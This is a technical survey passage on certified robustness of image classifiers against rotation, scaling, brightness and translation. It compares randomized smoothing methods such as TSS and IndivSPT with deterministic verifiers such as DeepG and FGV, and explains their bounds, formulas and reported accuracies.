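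Fischer and colleagues tested IndivSPT on 1,000 MNIST images with three attacked versions each, rotated by up to 10°. The smoothed classifier labelled 82% of the attacked images correctly, and for 81% of them IndivSPT certified that the label matched the original's. Calculating the error bound took 0.26 seconds per image, and smoothing took 25 seconds. A 10° range is not very demanding with σ = 30°, since only about 64% of the angles need to be safe.

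For shifts of up to one pixel along each axis, the classifier labelled 75% of the attacked images correctly and IndivSPT certified 59%. The error analysis took 14 seconds per image because the defender could rule out fewer of the possible shifts. In the conference version, Fischer and colleagues reported that the classifier labelled 98% of the rotated images correctly and that 76% of those had a certificate.

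### What the mask and the blur contribute

The defender applies the circular mask and the Gaussian blur to each rotated copy before adding pixel noise, so the inner layer has to cover only the composition error that remains after masking and blurring. The theorem still holds as long as the defender always applies the mask and blur, because they then count as part of the classifier.

Without the mask and blur, the noise would overwhelm the picture. On CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues cover E = 0.55 with pixel noise of standard deviation 0.3. They observed an error of 18.17 without the mask and blur, and covering it with the same inner vote share would take a standard deviation of about 10.

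IndivSPT needs the mask even on MNIST, where the corners are black, because the defender cannot assume that the corners cut off by a rotation were black. Each missing pixel could have had any value from 0 to 1, and a second rotation might bring it back into the picture. The mask removes this uncertainty. The blur is almost as important, since the share of certified images fell to 11% without it.

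Masking and blurring both discard information the network could have used. On MNIST, this did not change the accuracy of the base classifier used for rotations. On CIFAR-10, masking reduced the accuracy of the network used with per-image bounds from 75% to 70%, and adding blur did not reduce it further.

### Where the intervals become too wide

IndivSPT does not work on large photographs. Fischer and colleagues consider a bound of up to 2 manageable, but they obtained bounds of around 40 for ImageNet images. A person can easily recognise the reconstructed images, but they contain patterns of pixels whose values the method cannot narrow down.

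The pixel example shows how this can happen. With a weight of 0.37, a received value above 0.63 gives a useful lower limit on the original pixel, and a value below 0.37 gives a useful upper limit. A value in between gives no information. Images of handwritten digits are mostly pure black, and a received value of 0 means that every original pixel with a positive weight was also 0. Photographs contain many intermediate tones, and the uncertainty adds up over far more pixels.

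DistSPT avoids the reconstruction because it starts from known originals, but its interval bounds also take a lot of computation on large images. For ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues replaced these bounds with the largest error over ten random angles, so those certificates cover only random attacks.

The method also applies outside images, as long as combining two transformations adds their parameters, apart from a small error. Volume changes in a sound recording add exactly in decibels, except for the error from rounding to 16 bits. On 100 recordings of spoken commands, DistSPT had a certified accuracy of 89% for changes of 2 decibels and 69% for 4 decibels, though the error bound held for only about three-quarters of recordings. For eight of 100 altered recordings, the individual bound became far too large because amplification had clipped the loudest parts and erased the original values.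 The method cannot handle rotation combined with translation, even with perfect interpolation, because the order of the two matters and their parameters do not add.

Li and colleagues describe interval methods as not tight enough, and they certified a much larger share of images against rotation than Fischer and colleagues did with per-image bounds. For rotations of up to 30° on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of images, against 22% for Fischer and colleagues. For 50° on MNIST, they certified 97.4%, against 82%. The amount of pixel noise explains much of the gap on CIFAR-10. Fischer and colleagues needed noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.2 to cover the composition error for the 30° range. Li and colleagues used 0.05, because they have to cover only the nearest-sample distance.

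## Covering the range of angles by stratified sampling

A defender can certify a classifier against rotation by smoothing over pixel noise alone, without smoothing over angles. The smoothed classifier adds noise to the received image without rotating it, which gives an ordinary ℓ2 radius. This radius is far smaller than the distance between a photograph and the same photograph turned by 30°. But the defender can certify hundreds of rotated copies of the original, spaced so closely that every rotation in the range lies within the radius of one of them. Li and colleagues certify rotation and scaling this way, which avoids the composition error.

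### Differentially resolvable transformations

Li and colleagues call a transformation φ differentially resolvable if a second, resolvable transformation ψ leads from any transformed version of an image to any other. Formally, every image x must have a function δ_x such that

φ(x, α) = ψ(φ(x, β), δ_x(α, β)) for all parameters α and β.

Only ψ has to compose exactly. Unlike the resolving function γ_α of a resolvable transformation, δ_x may depend on the image.

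The simplest choice for ψ adds a pixel difference to the image, ψ(x, δ) = x + δ. This is additive, since adding δ and then δ′ is the same as adding δ + δ′. The function δ_x(α, β) is then φ(x, α) − φ(x, β), the difference between the two transformed images. For a photograph rotated by 10° and by 10.1°, that difference is a faint outline along the edges.

Any two images of the same size have a difference, so this choice works for every transformation that keeps the image size fixed. Li and colleagues describe the class as transformations whose pixel values change continuously with the parameter, apart from a finite number of jumps, but the definition doesn't require continuity. Even a transformation that replaced the photograph with unrelated static at every angle would qualify. Membership is therefore little evidence that a transformation can be certified. That depends on whether neighbouring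 parameters give images close enough for a pixel-noise certificate to cover the difference.

Li and colleagues classify rotation, scaling and their combinations with brightness as differentially resolvable, and brightness alone as resolvable. Brightness would also pass the weaker test of differential resolvability, but certifying it by sampling would take many more votes. With pixel-noise radii of 0.5 on ImageNet, covering brightness shifts of ±0.4 would take about 310 sampled shifts, each with its own vote. Smoothing over brightness takes one vote.

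### The covering certificate

To certify an image x over a range S of angles, the defender picks N angles α₁, …, α_N in S and rotates x by each of them. The defender then runs the smoothed classifier, with Gaussian pixel noise of standard deviation σ, on all N copies. It must return the same class A every time. Each copy also gets a certified radius from the usual formula, and R is the smallest of these radii. If M_S is the nearest-sample distance, the largest distance from any rotated image in the range to the closest sampled one, the certificate holds when

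M_S < R.

For any angle α the attacker picks, some sampled copy lies within M_S of φ(x, α). Since M_S is smaller than that copy's radius, the smoothed classifier returns A on φ(x, α) too. In their slides on the method, *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, Li, Weber and colleagues describe the sampled angles as an ε-cover, meaning that every angle in the range is within ε of a sample. If the image moves by at most some fixed distance per degree, a small enough ε keeps every rotated image close to a sampled one.

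The noise is now on the pixels instead of the angle, so all N copies must pass for the image to get a certificate. A vote over random angles can succeed even if some are unsafe, and Fischer and colleagues needed only about 84% of the angles to be safe for a 30° certificate.

The width of the noise does not limit the range of angles that can be certified. A defender can cover more angles by sampling more of them, as long as the base classifier still recognises the image. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained a network on random rotations of up to 35° and certified 63.6% of images for 30°, 57.6% for 40°, 48.2% for 50° and 37.4% for 60°. Their strongest attack at 60° left an accuracy of 46.8%, so the certification method accounts for at most about nine percentage points of the shortfall from 100% at that angle.

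The condition M_S < R is stricter than the proof requires, because it compares the largest distance anywhere in the range with the smallest radius at any sample. The defender could instead compare the distances within each gap between neighbouring samples with the radii at that gap's two ends. This would certify at least as many images, but would require tracking each gap separately.

### Bounding the distance between samples

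The remaining task is to find an upper bound on M_S, which a finer grid alone cannot provide. Li and colleagues find one by combining two levels of sampling, which they call stratified sampling, with a limit on how fast the distance can change between samples.

At the first level, N evenly spaced angles divide the range S = [a, b] into N − 1 gaps. For each sampled angle αᵢ, define the squared distance

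gᵢ(α) = ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, αᵢ)‖₂².

Within the gap from αᵢ to αᵢ₊₁, the distance to the nearer end is the square root of the smaller of gᵢ(α) and gᵢ₊₁(α). The defender needs an upper bound Mᵢ on this smaller value over the gap. The square root of the largest Mᵢ is then an upper bound on M_S.

At the second level, n evenly spaced angles, including the two ends, divide each gap into n − 1 smaller steps of width

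h = (b − a) / ((N − 1)(n − 1)).

The defender calculates gᵢ and gᵢ₊₁ exactly at all these angles. To bound the functions between these angles, the defender uses a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that neither function changes by more than L times the change in angle.

Consider a single step, with values u and v of gᵢ at its two ends. At a distance t from the left end, gᵢ is at most u + Lt, and seen from the right end it is at most v + L(h − t). A number below two limits is also below their average, so gᵢ is at most

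(u + v)/2 + Lh/2

everywhere in the step. The same holds for gᵢ₊₁. The defender takes the smaller of the two bounds for each step and the largest result over all steps in the gap as Mᵢ. The formula in the main text of the paper adds Lh instead of Lh/2, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

For the row (0, 1, 0) from the earlier examples, with first-level samples at shifts of zero and one pixel, the true nearest-sample distance is 0.707. For a shift of t pixels between these samples, g₁(t) = 2t² and g₂(t) = 2(1 − t)². Neither function changes faster than 4 per pixel of shift, so L = 4.

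| Second-level samples n | Step width h | Bound on M_S, adding Lh/2 | Bound on M_S, adding Lh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.118 | 1.500 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.781 | 0.900 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.714 | 0.728 |

More second-level samples bring the bound down towards 0.707 but never below it. The defender can reduce the distance itself only by adding first-level samples, each of which requires a vote.

### How fast a rotating image can change

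The method needs a value of L that is valid for the given image and quick to compute. Li and colleagues derive one from the movement of each output pixel's source point, the place in the original image where the software reads that pixel's value. As the angle grows, the source point moves along a circle around the centre at d pixels per radian, where d is the pixel's distance from the centre. Pixels near the edge of the image therefore change fastest.

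How much the interpolated value changes as the source point moves depends on the local contrast. If the four original pixels around the point differ by at most m_Δ, the value changes by at most √2·m_Δ per pixel of movement, where the factor √2 allows for diagonal movement. In a patch of uniform sky, m_Δ is zero, so the rotation doesn't change the value.

Because gᵢ is a squared distance, its rate of change also depends on how far the pixel already is from its value at αᵢ. Pixel values are never negative, so this difference is at most m̄, the brightest of the original pixels the source point passes. The constant for rotation is

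L = max over gaps of Σ 2 · d · m_Δ · m̄,

where the sum runs over the colour channels and all pixels inside the circular mask. For each gap, m_Δ and m̄ cover every original pixel that contributes to the output pixel while the angle moves from one end of the gap to the other.

The paper's derivation contains two errors: it gives the speed of the source point as √2·d instead of d, and it omits a factor of 2 that comes from squaring the difference. Correcting both changes the leading factor of each term from 2 to 2√2. The final bound is still valid because it adds Lh where Lh/2 would be enough, which more than makes up for the shortfall. An appendix also gives the version with Lh/2, but the proof doesn't support using that version with the printed L.

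A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels across, and the circle contains about 750 pixels, or 2,260 values in three colours, at an average distance of 10.3 pixels from the centre. If m_Δ were 0.2 and m̄ were 0.6 everywhere, L would be about 5,600 per radian. With the same m_Δ and m̄, an image 224 pixels across would have an L about 370 times as large, because it has more pixels and they lie farther from the centre.

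These values of L are very conservative. With 556 samples over ±10°, the source point of even a pixel at the rim of the circle moves only about a hundredth of a pixel between consecutive samples. The pixel's value can change by at most 1.4% of the local colour range, but the formula allows for a change as large as the value of its brightest neighbour. Using the smaller bound would reduce L by a factor of more than 200 in this example, so a much coarser second level would be enough.

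### The mask, and the jumps in scaling

A Lipschitz constant exists only if no pixel value jumps. Rotation would cause jumps in the corners, where a pixel switches from picture to padding when its source point leaves the image. The circular mask removes these jumps. The defender also applies the mask to every incoming image, so it does not matter whether an attacker fills the corners with black, a reflection or real scenery from a camera.

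Scaling has no such circle. To resize an image by a factor α, the software reads each output pixel from a source point at 1/α times its distance from the centre. When the image shrinks, the source points of the outer pixels fall outside the original, and those pixels turn black a whole frame at a time. For example, when a CIFAR-10 image shrinks to just below full size, its outermost 124 pixels all turn black at once. In a uniformly mid-grey image, this jump has an ℓ2 length of about 9.6, while the pixel noise Li and colleagues use on CIFAR-10 certifies radii well below 1.

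The defender knows in advance at which scales the jumps occur. Li and colleagues show that the number of jumps is at most the sum of the image's width and height in pixels, so with enough first-level samples no gap between samples contains more than one. The defender splits a gap that contains a jump at the jump and compares the images on each side only with the sample on the same side. The nearest usable sample can then be almost a full gap away, instead of at most half a gap.

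The paper's printed formula pairs each side with the sample across the jump, apparently because two indices were swapped. It still gives an upper bound, but the bound is so large that it could hardly certify anything. Li and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 58.8% on CIFAR-10 for scaling by up to 30% in either direction, so their software presumably uses the correct pairing.

The Lipschitz constant for scaling has the same form as for rotation. The source point moves at a rate of d/α² per unit of scale, which is greatest at the smallest scale a. The printed term, √2 · d · m_Δ · m̄ / a², is half of what the proof supports. Adding Lh instead of Lh/2 exactly offsets this.

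Attackers may also fill the empty border with something other than black. Li and colleagues suggest blackening every pixel that the smallest allowed scale would leave empty. This would remove the jumps as well, because the remaining pixels always have a source point inside the image. However, if the smallest scale is 0.7, this leaves the classifier only 49% of the image's area.

### What the second level saves

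For one of their CIFAR-10 tests, Li and colleagues used 556 first-level angles with 200 second-level angles in each gap. Sampling on a single level with the same fine spacing would take about 111,000 angles. Each angle would need its own vote, which runs up to 10,000 noisy copies through the network, so one small image could take more than a billion network runs. With two levels, only the 556 first-level angles need a vote, which limits the total to 5.6 million runs.

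The method still needs a fine grid of angles, but only for rotating the image and measuring distances. On CIFAR-10, this took less than two seconds per image with ten processes in parallel. Because these steps don't involve the classifier, a defender can calculate the bounds for a test set once and reuse them for every network.

### Stopping the votes early

Even 5.6 million runs would be slow, and most of them are unnecessary. The certificate requires only that the radius at every sampled angle exceed the bound on M_S, by any margin. Li and colleagues therefore sample in batches, a procedure they call progressive sampling. After each batch, they update the lower bound on pA and the resulting radius. As soon as the radius exceeds the required value, they move on to the next angle. If it is still too small after 10,000 copies, they give up on the image without testing the remaining angles.

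The saving depends on how large the required radius is compared with σ. If all noisy copies get the correct label, a radius of 1σ takes 77 copies, 2σ takes 575 and 3σ takes about 9,800. Li and colleagues used batches of 256 on CIFAR-10, so a radius of 1σ takes one batch and 3σ takes 39. With 10,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed about 3.01σ.

These figures depend on the confidence level of each test. Li and colleagues allow a total error probability of 0.1% per image and divide it equally among the angles, so with 556 angles each test has an error probability of about 0.00018%. This would keep the total within 0.1% if each angle were tested once, but the procedure repeats the test after every batch, up to 40 times, without lowering the error probability of each test. An angle that should fail therefore gets up to 40 chances to pass by luck, and the paper does not correct for this.

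The guarantee still holds, because dividing the 0.1% equally among the angles is stricter than necessary. A false certificate requires every angle to pass, including at least one that should have failed. It is enough to limit the chance that this one angle passes, which over 40 attempts is at most 40 × 0.00018%, or about 0.007%. Dividing the 0.1% by the number of attempts instead would also be valid here, and would need about 20% fewer copies when all the copies agree.

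### Adding brightness and pixel noise

An attacker who rotates a photograph may also brighten it. Brightness is resolvable, so the defender can smooth over it directly by adding a random brightness shift with standard deviation σ_b to every noisy copy. The sampled angles stay the same.

Suppose the attacker may shift the brightness by up to b₀, without clipping. The attacked image then differs from the nearest sampled copy by a pixel difference of length at most M_S and a brightness shift of at most b₀. By the Gaussian condition for several parameters, with R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), the certificate becomes

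R > √(M_S² + (σ²/σ_b²) · b₀²).

The attacker may also add arbitrary pixel noise with an ℓ2 length of up to r. In the worst case this noise points in the same direction as the difference from the nearest sample, so the two lengths add:

R > √((M_S + r)² + (σ²/σ_b²) · b₀²).

For rotations of up to 30° and brightness shifts of up to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues set σ = 0.05 and σ_b = 0.2. The brightness term under the root is then 0.05², although a shift of 0.2 has an ℓ2 length of about 11. If M_S were 0.05, rotation alone would require a pA of 0.841 at every sampled angle. Adding brightness would raise this to 0.921, and also adding pixel noise of length 0.05 would raise it to 0.987.

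The table shows the certified accuracies that Li and colleagues report for the smaller datasets.

| Dataset and range | Alone | With brightness | With brightness and pixel noise up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 97.4% | 97.0% (±0.2) | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 70.6% | 70.2% (±0.1) | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 61.4% (±0.2) | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 54.2% (±0.3) | 51.2% |

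For rotation on CIFAR-10, a pixel perturbation far too faint to see reduces accuracy more than a visible change in brightness does. The perturbation increases the distance that the narrow pixel smoothing noise has to cover, while the brightness change is handled by separate smoothing noise.

Li and colleagues include these combinations to represent an attacker who carries out the transformation imprecisely. The allowance r can also cover rounding an attacked image to 8 bits. Within the circle of a CIFAR-10 image, rounding adds an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.093 and typically about 0.054, so an allowance of 0.05 is slightly too small.

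### How fine the grids have to be

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the second level on CIFAR-10, for rotations of up to 10° combined with brightness shifts of up to 0.1. With N fixed at 556 and σ at 0.05, they certified 42.0% of images using n = 200 and 70.2% using n = 2,000. The classifier and the sampled angles were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from a tighter bound on M_S.

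With n = 200, the average bound was 0.131. For this bound, the formula above gives a required radius of about 0.133, or 2.67σ, so the classifier would have to label more than 99.6% of the noisy copies correctly at each of the 556 angles. No classifier can pass on an image whose bound is larger than about 0.148, because the required radius is then above 3.01σ, the largest radius that 10,000 copies can establish.

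Most of that bound seems to come from the Lipschitz term. In the rough example above, L was about 5,600 per radian, and with n = 200 the step width is 3.2 millionths of a radian, so Lh is 0.0177. That alone gives a distance of 0.133, close to the reported average. Using ten times as many second-level angles reduces Lh to a tenth, but because this distance is the square root of Lh, it falls only to 0.042. The extra angles increased the time to calculate the bound from 2 to 22.5 seconds per image.

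A defender can also compensate for a loose bound with wider pixel noise, but this usually lowers accuracy. With n = 2,000, certified accuracy fell from 70.2% at σ = 0.05 to 65.2% at σ = 0.09 and 61.2% at σ = 0.12. Li and colleagues conclude that more samples take more computing time but allow a smaller σ, which improves both certified and clean accuracy.

### More than one parameter to cover

For new transformations, Li and colleagues recommend smoothing over the resolvable parameters and sampling the others densely. Adding a resolvable parameter, such as brightness, leaves the number of votes unchanged, but each additional densely sampled parameter multiplies it.

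If an attacker may both rotate and scale the image, the defender has to cover a rectangle of angles and scales. With 556 values of each, there are about 309,000 combinations, all of which need a vote and must pass. The spacing also has to be somewhat finer, because an image in the middle of a grid cell differs from the nearest sample in both angle and scale. The fine grid grows too, from 111,000 images to about 12 billion. At the speed Li and colleagues report for rotation on CIFAR-10, calculating the distances alone would take about 60 hours per image. A third parameter of this kind would multiply everything by several hundred again.

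Li and colleagues therefore certify rotation and scaling only separately, either alone or combined with brightness changes and pixel noise. They add that combining more than two transformations often produces unrealistic images that even people find hard to recognise, so proofs for such combinations would be less useful in practice.

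## Passing bounds on the transformed image through the network

The certificates so far all rely on random samples, but another family of methods uses none. These verifiers first enclose every image the attacker can produce in a simple region, such as a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. They then calculate, layer by layer, what the network could output for images in that region. If the correct class always gets the highest score, the attacker cannot change the prediction. The proof applies to the ordinary network, with no smoothing. However, a simple region also contains images that no rotation can produce, and the proof succeeds only if the network classifies those correctly too.

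### Trying every distinct image

Nearest-neighbour interpolation produces only finitely many images, so no enclosure is needed. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduces VeriVis, a tool that finds and tests them all. As an image turns, each pixel moves along a circle, and its rounded position changes only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. VeriVis calculates all these crossing angles from the image size. The image stays the same between consecutive crossings, so testing one angle from each gap is enough.

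For rotations of ±2°, this gives at most 8,370 angles for an image 100 pixels wide and 95,496 for one 224 pixels wide. The count grows roughly with the cube of the width. Fischer and colleagues cite a time of 714 seconds per image for this method, using 224-pixel images and VGG-19, a large ImageNet network. A range of ±30° would need about fifteen times as many angles and take about three hours per image.

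Enumeration treats the network as a black box, so the network's size affects only the running time. Pei and colleagues used it to test commercial image-recognition services, though only for transformations with few cases. Every failure it finds is a real counterexample. Across ten test images, an average of 8,783 rotations per image within ±2° changed VGG-16's classification.

With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change continuously with the angle, and Fischer and colleagues consider enumerating the rotated images infeasible. The verifier then has to compute bounds that contain all of them.

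### Intervals and lines for one pixel

Suppose an attacker can shift a black image with a single white pixel t pixels to the right and t pixels down, where t is between 0 and 1. Bilinear interpolation gives the pixel below and to the right of the white one the value p = t². The simplest enclosure is the interval 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. A pair of lines is more precise, because t² always lies between t − ¼ and t. The lines are 0.25 apart at every t, compared with a width of 1 for the interval.

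Lines also capture how pixels change together. The white pixel itself fades to q = (1 − t)², which is never below ¾ − t. Suppose a network chooses class A whenever p + q is greater than 0.4. The intervals allow both pixels to be 0 at once, so they prove nothing. Adding the two lower lines gives

p + q ≥ (t − ¼) + (¾ − t) = ½,

which proves that the network always chooses A.

Splitting the range of t into K equal pieces and verifying each one separately tightens both enclosures, but at different rates. The average width of the intervals falls to 1/K, and the gap between the lines falls to 1/(4K²). With ten pieces, these are 0.1 and 0.0025. Proving the example with intervals takes at least ten pieces. In the piece from 0.4 to 0.5, p is then at least 0.16 and q at least 0.25, so their sum is at least 0.41.

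### Making the lines valid

In a real photograph, each pixel's value follows a different irregular curve as the angle changes, and the verifier has to find good lines for all of them. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) do this with a system called DeepG in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. DeepG first calculates the pixel's value at a sample of angles. It then finds the line that stays below all the sampled values and is closest to them on average. This line may still cross the curve between samples, so DeepG lowers it until it is certain to stay below the whole curve. It finds the upper line in the same way.

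In the example, suppose DeepG samples t² at 0, ½ and 1. One of the best linear lower bounds for these samples is 1.5t − 0.5. At t = 0.75 this line is at 0.625, above the true value of 0.5625, so it has to come down by at least 0.0625. To find how far it must lower the line to be safe, DeepG uses a Lipschitz constant, as Li and colleagues do for distances between images. The difference between the curve and the line changes by at most 1.5 per unit of t. If DeepG divides the range into 100 pieces and checks the midpoint of each, the line could be above the curve by up to 0.0075 more than at the nearest midpoint, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.07.

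### From pixels to a prediction

The verifier now carries these bounds through the network. Weighted sums add little error, because a weighted sum of lines is another line. The bounds lose precision at the steps in between, which in most networks replace negative values with zero. If the input x to such a step can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the lowest straight line that stays above the output is (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 this line gives 0.5, although the true output is 0. Errors like this arise at many units in every layer, and later layers can amplify them, which makes deep networks hard to verify. At the end, the verifier checks that the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score.

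Even the tightest linear bounds on the pixels would not let the verifier cover a wide range of angles in one pass. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) proves that a single pass with linear bounds also certifies every blend of the images it covers. A blend of a photograph rotated by −30° and by 30° looks like a double exposure, and a good network may well misclassify it. Splitting the range into small intervals avoids this problem because blends of nearly identical images look like the images themselves.

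### Writing the transformation as extra layers

Mohapatra and colleagues avoid a separate enclosure by writing the transformation as extra layers at the front of the network. The enlarged network takes the transformation parameter as its input, so an existing verifier for small input changes can handle it. Their method is called Semantify-NN. Brightness and contrast fit especially well. With ReLU(z) standing for the larger of z and 0, changing a pixel x and clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1 gives

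ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1).

This is an ordinary network layer, and it includes the clipping that Li and colleagues leave out.

Linking the pixels through a shared parameter makes it possible to certify much larger changes of hue, which is measured as an angle on the colour wheel. For a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 units, separate limits for each pixel certified an average shift of 1.7°. The extra layers raised this to 21°, and splitting the range raised it to 58°. A grid search found successful attacks at an average of 87°, so the true average limit is no higher.

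Rotation is harder because each original pixel affects a given output pixel only within a narrow range of angles. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, the method certified an average of 0.006° in one pass. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that ordinary splitting would take about 40,000 pieces, each with its own full calculation. They divide the range into half-degree intervals and each interval into 100 smaller pieces. The pieces within an interval share one set of linear bounds for the network's layers, which avoids most of the computation. This raised the average certified rotation to 14.8° on CIFAR-10, where attacks succeeded at 37.5° on average, and to 46.2° on an MNIST network, where they succeeded at 51.4°.

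### Smoothing against bounds on small images

Li and colleagues compared their smoothing method with these verifiers. In the table, a range in brackets means they tested the other method on an easier range than their own. The sign ≤ marks an upper limit on what that method could certify over the full range.

| Dataset and range | TSS | DeepG | Intervals | Semantify-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 70.6% | 62.5% | 20.2% | – |
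| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 10.6% | 0.0% | ≤ 49.37% |
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 97.4% | ≤ 85.8% (±30°) | ≤ 6.0% (±30°) | ≤ 92.48% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| MNIST, scaling ±30% | 97.2% | 85.0% | 16.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10, contrast and brightness ±40% | 82.4% | 0.0% (±30%) | 0.0% (±30%) | – |
| MNIST, contrast and brightness ±50% | 97.6% | ≤ 0.4% (±30%) | 0.0% (±30%) | ≤ 74% (contrast ±5%) |

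Smoothing certified more images in every row, and its lead on CIFAR-10 grew sharply from 10° to 30°. However, Li and colleagues, who developed TSS, ran the comparison. They trained their own networks for TSS but tested DeepG and intervals on networks supplied with the DeepG software, so the differences reflect the networks and their training as well as the methods of proof. Balunovic and colleagues report their own results for DeepG under different conditions.

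Li and colleagues also limited computing time, tuning DeepG and the interval method to spend about 1,000 seconds on each image. TSS took 53 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ±10° and 141 seconds for ±30°. The limit probably mattered little at ±10°. *Certified geometric robustness* reports a later test without the limit, in which DeepG certified 65% of 100 CIFAR-10 images, only slightly more than with it, and took 2,390 seconds per image on a slower processor.

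Li and colleagues could not find the code for Semantify-NN, so its figures are upper limits they calculated from the average certified angles that Mohapatra and colleagues report. If the average is 14.81°, at most 14.81/30, or 49.37%, of images can have a certified angle of 30° or more. The true share could be much lower. At ±10°, the same calculation gives an uninformative limit above 100%.

The brightness results also involve different attacks, because Semantify-NN accounts for the clipping of pixel values and TSS does not. Li and colleagues state that DeepG does not account for clipping either. But *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) attributes the formula with clipping to both DeepG and Semantify-NN. If that is right, DeepG also certified against a different attack from TSS.

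Li and colleagues compared smoothing with exhaustive enumeration for translation, using networks they had trained themselves. On CIFAR-10, with shifts of up to 20 pixels, smoothing certified 80.8% of images and enumeration 65.0%. Enumeration certifies every image on which a classifier is robust, so the difference must come from the classifier. They presumably ran enumeration on the network without smoothing, and voting over random shifts made the predictions more stable. On MNIST, with shifts of up to eight pixels, smoothing certified 99.6% of images and enumeration 98.8%.

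### Training a network for its verifier

Since 2021, deterministic verifiers have become much faster. Yang and colleagues returned to simple intervals and wrote a verifier, FGV, that runs efficiently on graphics processors. The positions and interpolation weights of rotated pixels don't depend on the image, so FGV calculates them once and reuses them for a whole batch. Yang and colleagues report that FGV is 60 to 42,600 times as fast as earlier verifiers, and they tested it on full sets of 10,000 images.

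The verifier is fast enough to use during training. For each training image, Yang and colleagues draw a random angle and calculate intervals for a small range of angles around it. They then train the network to reduce both its ordinary error at that angle and the worst error the intervals allow, so it learns to give answers that can be verified with interval bounds.

*Certified geometric robustness* instead speeds up DeepG without requiring special training. Its tool, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. It was up to 526 times as fast as DeepG with the same certified accuracy. The table shows results for Super-DeepG and FGV. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

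| Network | Rotation | Verifier | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, supplied with DeepG | ±10° | FGV | 23% | 44 s |
| | | Super-DeepG | 65% | 1.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, trained for FGV | ±10° | FGV | 63.2% | 1.04 s |
| | | Super-DeepG | 63.1% | 0.97 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, no geometric training | ±5° | FGV | 10% | 10.9 s |
| | | Super-DeepG | 18% | 3.7 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, trained for FGV | ±5° | FGV | 13.1% | 0.79 s |
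| | | Super-DeepG | 13.0% | 1.28 s |

FGV's success depends mostly on how the network was trained. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for FGV, it certified 63.2% of images by dividing the 20° range into 100,000 pieces. On DeepG's network, FGV's certified accuracy stopped rising at 23%, even with ten million pieces. In exact arithmetic, smaller pieces should keep improving the result, so rounding may have contributed to this limit. On Tiny ImageNet, FGV ran out of memory when the pieces were made smaller.

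At ±10° on CIFAR-10, the best deterministic results are now within about six points of the 70.6% that Li and colleagues reported for smoothing, and they take a couple of seconds instead of 53. The comparison is rough because the networks, test images and hardware differ. FGV is also still far from handling full-size photographs, since the network trained for it on Tiny ImageNet rotations classifies only 26% of unaltered images correctly.

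### Tighter shapes and wider searches

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses each pixel's curve more closely by using several lines on each side instead of one. For MNIST rotations of ±30° split into 6° pieces, this certified 91% of images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. But it took 28 seconds per image because it relies on an exact solver that scales poorly to large networks. With 1° pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98% of images, which was every image the network classified correctly, in 0.4 seconds. On this network, splitting the range more finely helped more than enclosing the curves more closely.

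In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended the piecewise method to flat scenes, such as a traffic sign or a runway, seen by a moving camera. They report bounds up to 7% tighter and running times up to 89% shorter than with the 2024 method.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) targets larger networks by skipping the layer-by-layer calculation. Its method, GeoRobust, searches the parameter range for the transformation that harms the classifier most, repeatedly dividing the range and testing the most promising parts. GeoRobust also gives a lower bound on the classifier's worst-case performance, but it estimates the necessary Lipschitz constant from the points it has tested. If the network's output changes more steeply somewhere between those points, the bound can be wrong. DeepG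 avoids this problem because it needs a Lipschitz constant only for the rotated image, and it can bound that constant from the interpolation formula.

The main practical difference from smoothing is therefore still the size of network that can be certified. Fischer and colleagues noted in 2020 that methods based on linear bounds did not scale to ResNet-50 or to ImageNet. Newer verifiers have reached Tiny ImageNet, but with low certified accuracy. Among the deterministic methods that provide a full proof, only enumeration handles standard ImageNet networks. For rotation, it requires nearest-neighbour interpolation and a narrow range of angles.

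### What certainty adds

Yang and colleagues argue that statistical certificates may be inadequate for uses such as autonomous driving, because they can declare a vulnerable image safe. At the usual error rate of 0.1% per image, the expected number of false certificates is at most one per thousand images. When all the noisy copies of an image get the same label, a defender can lower the rate to one in a million by using only about twice as many copies. This leaves a small risk that a deterministic proof does not have.

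A larger practical advantage is that the certified network runs only once per image. A smoothed classifier needs a vote over random draws for every image, which can take up to 10,000 runs of the network according to Yang and colleagues. Its certificate also applies to the vote over all possible draws, so a device that samples only a few of them can, by chance, return a different class from the certified one.

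According to Fischer and colleagues, deterministic verifiers share TSS's limitation of providing only a distributional guarantee against rotation, not an individual one.

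## Transformations without a simple formula: deformations, 3D scenes and learned changes

The methods described so far need either a rule for combining two transformations into one or a bound on how fast the image changes with the transformation's parameters. Researchers have derived these for blur, brightness, rotation and scaling, but they are much harder to find for rippling distortions, camera movement through a room or a change in facial expression. Several methods certify such changes by using a substitute for the rule or bound, and the choice of substitute determines which attacks the certificate covers.

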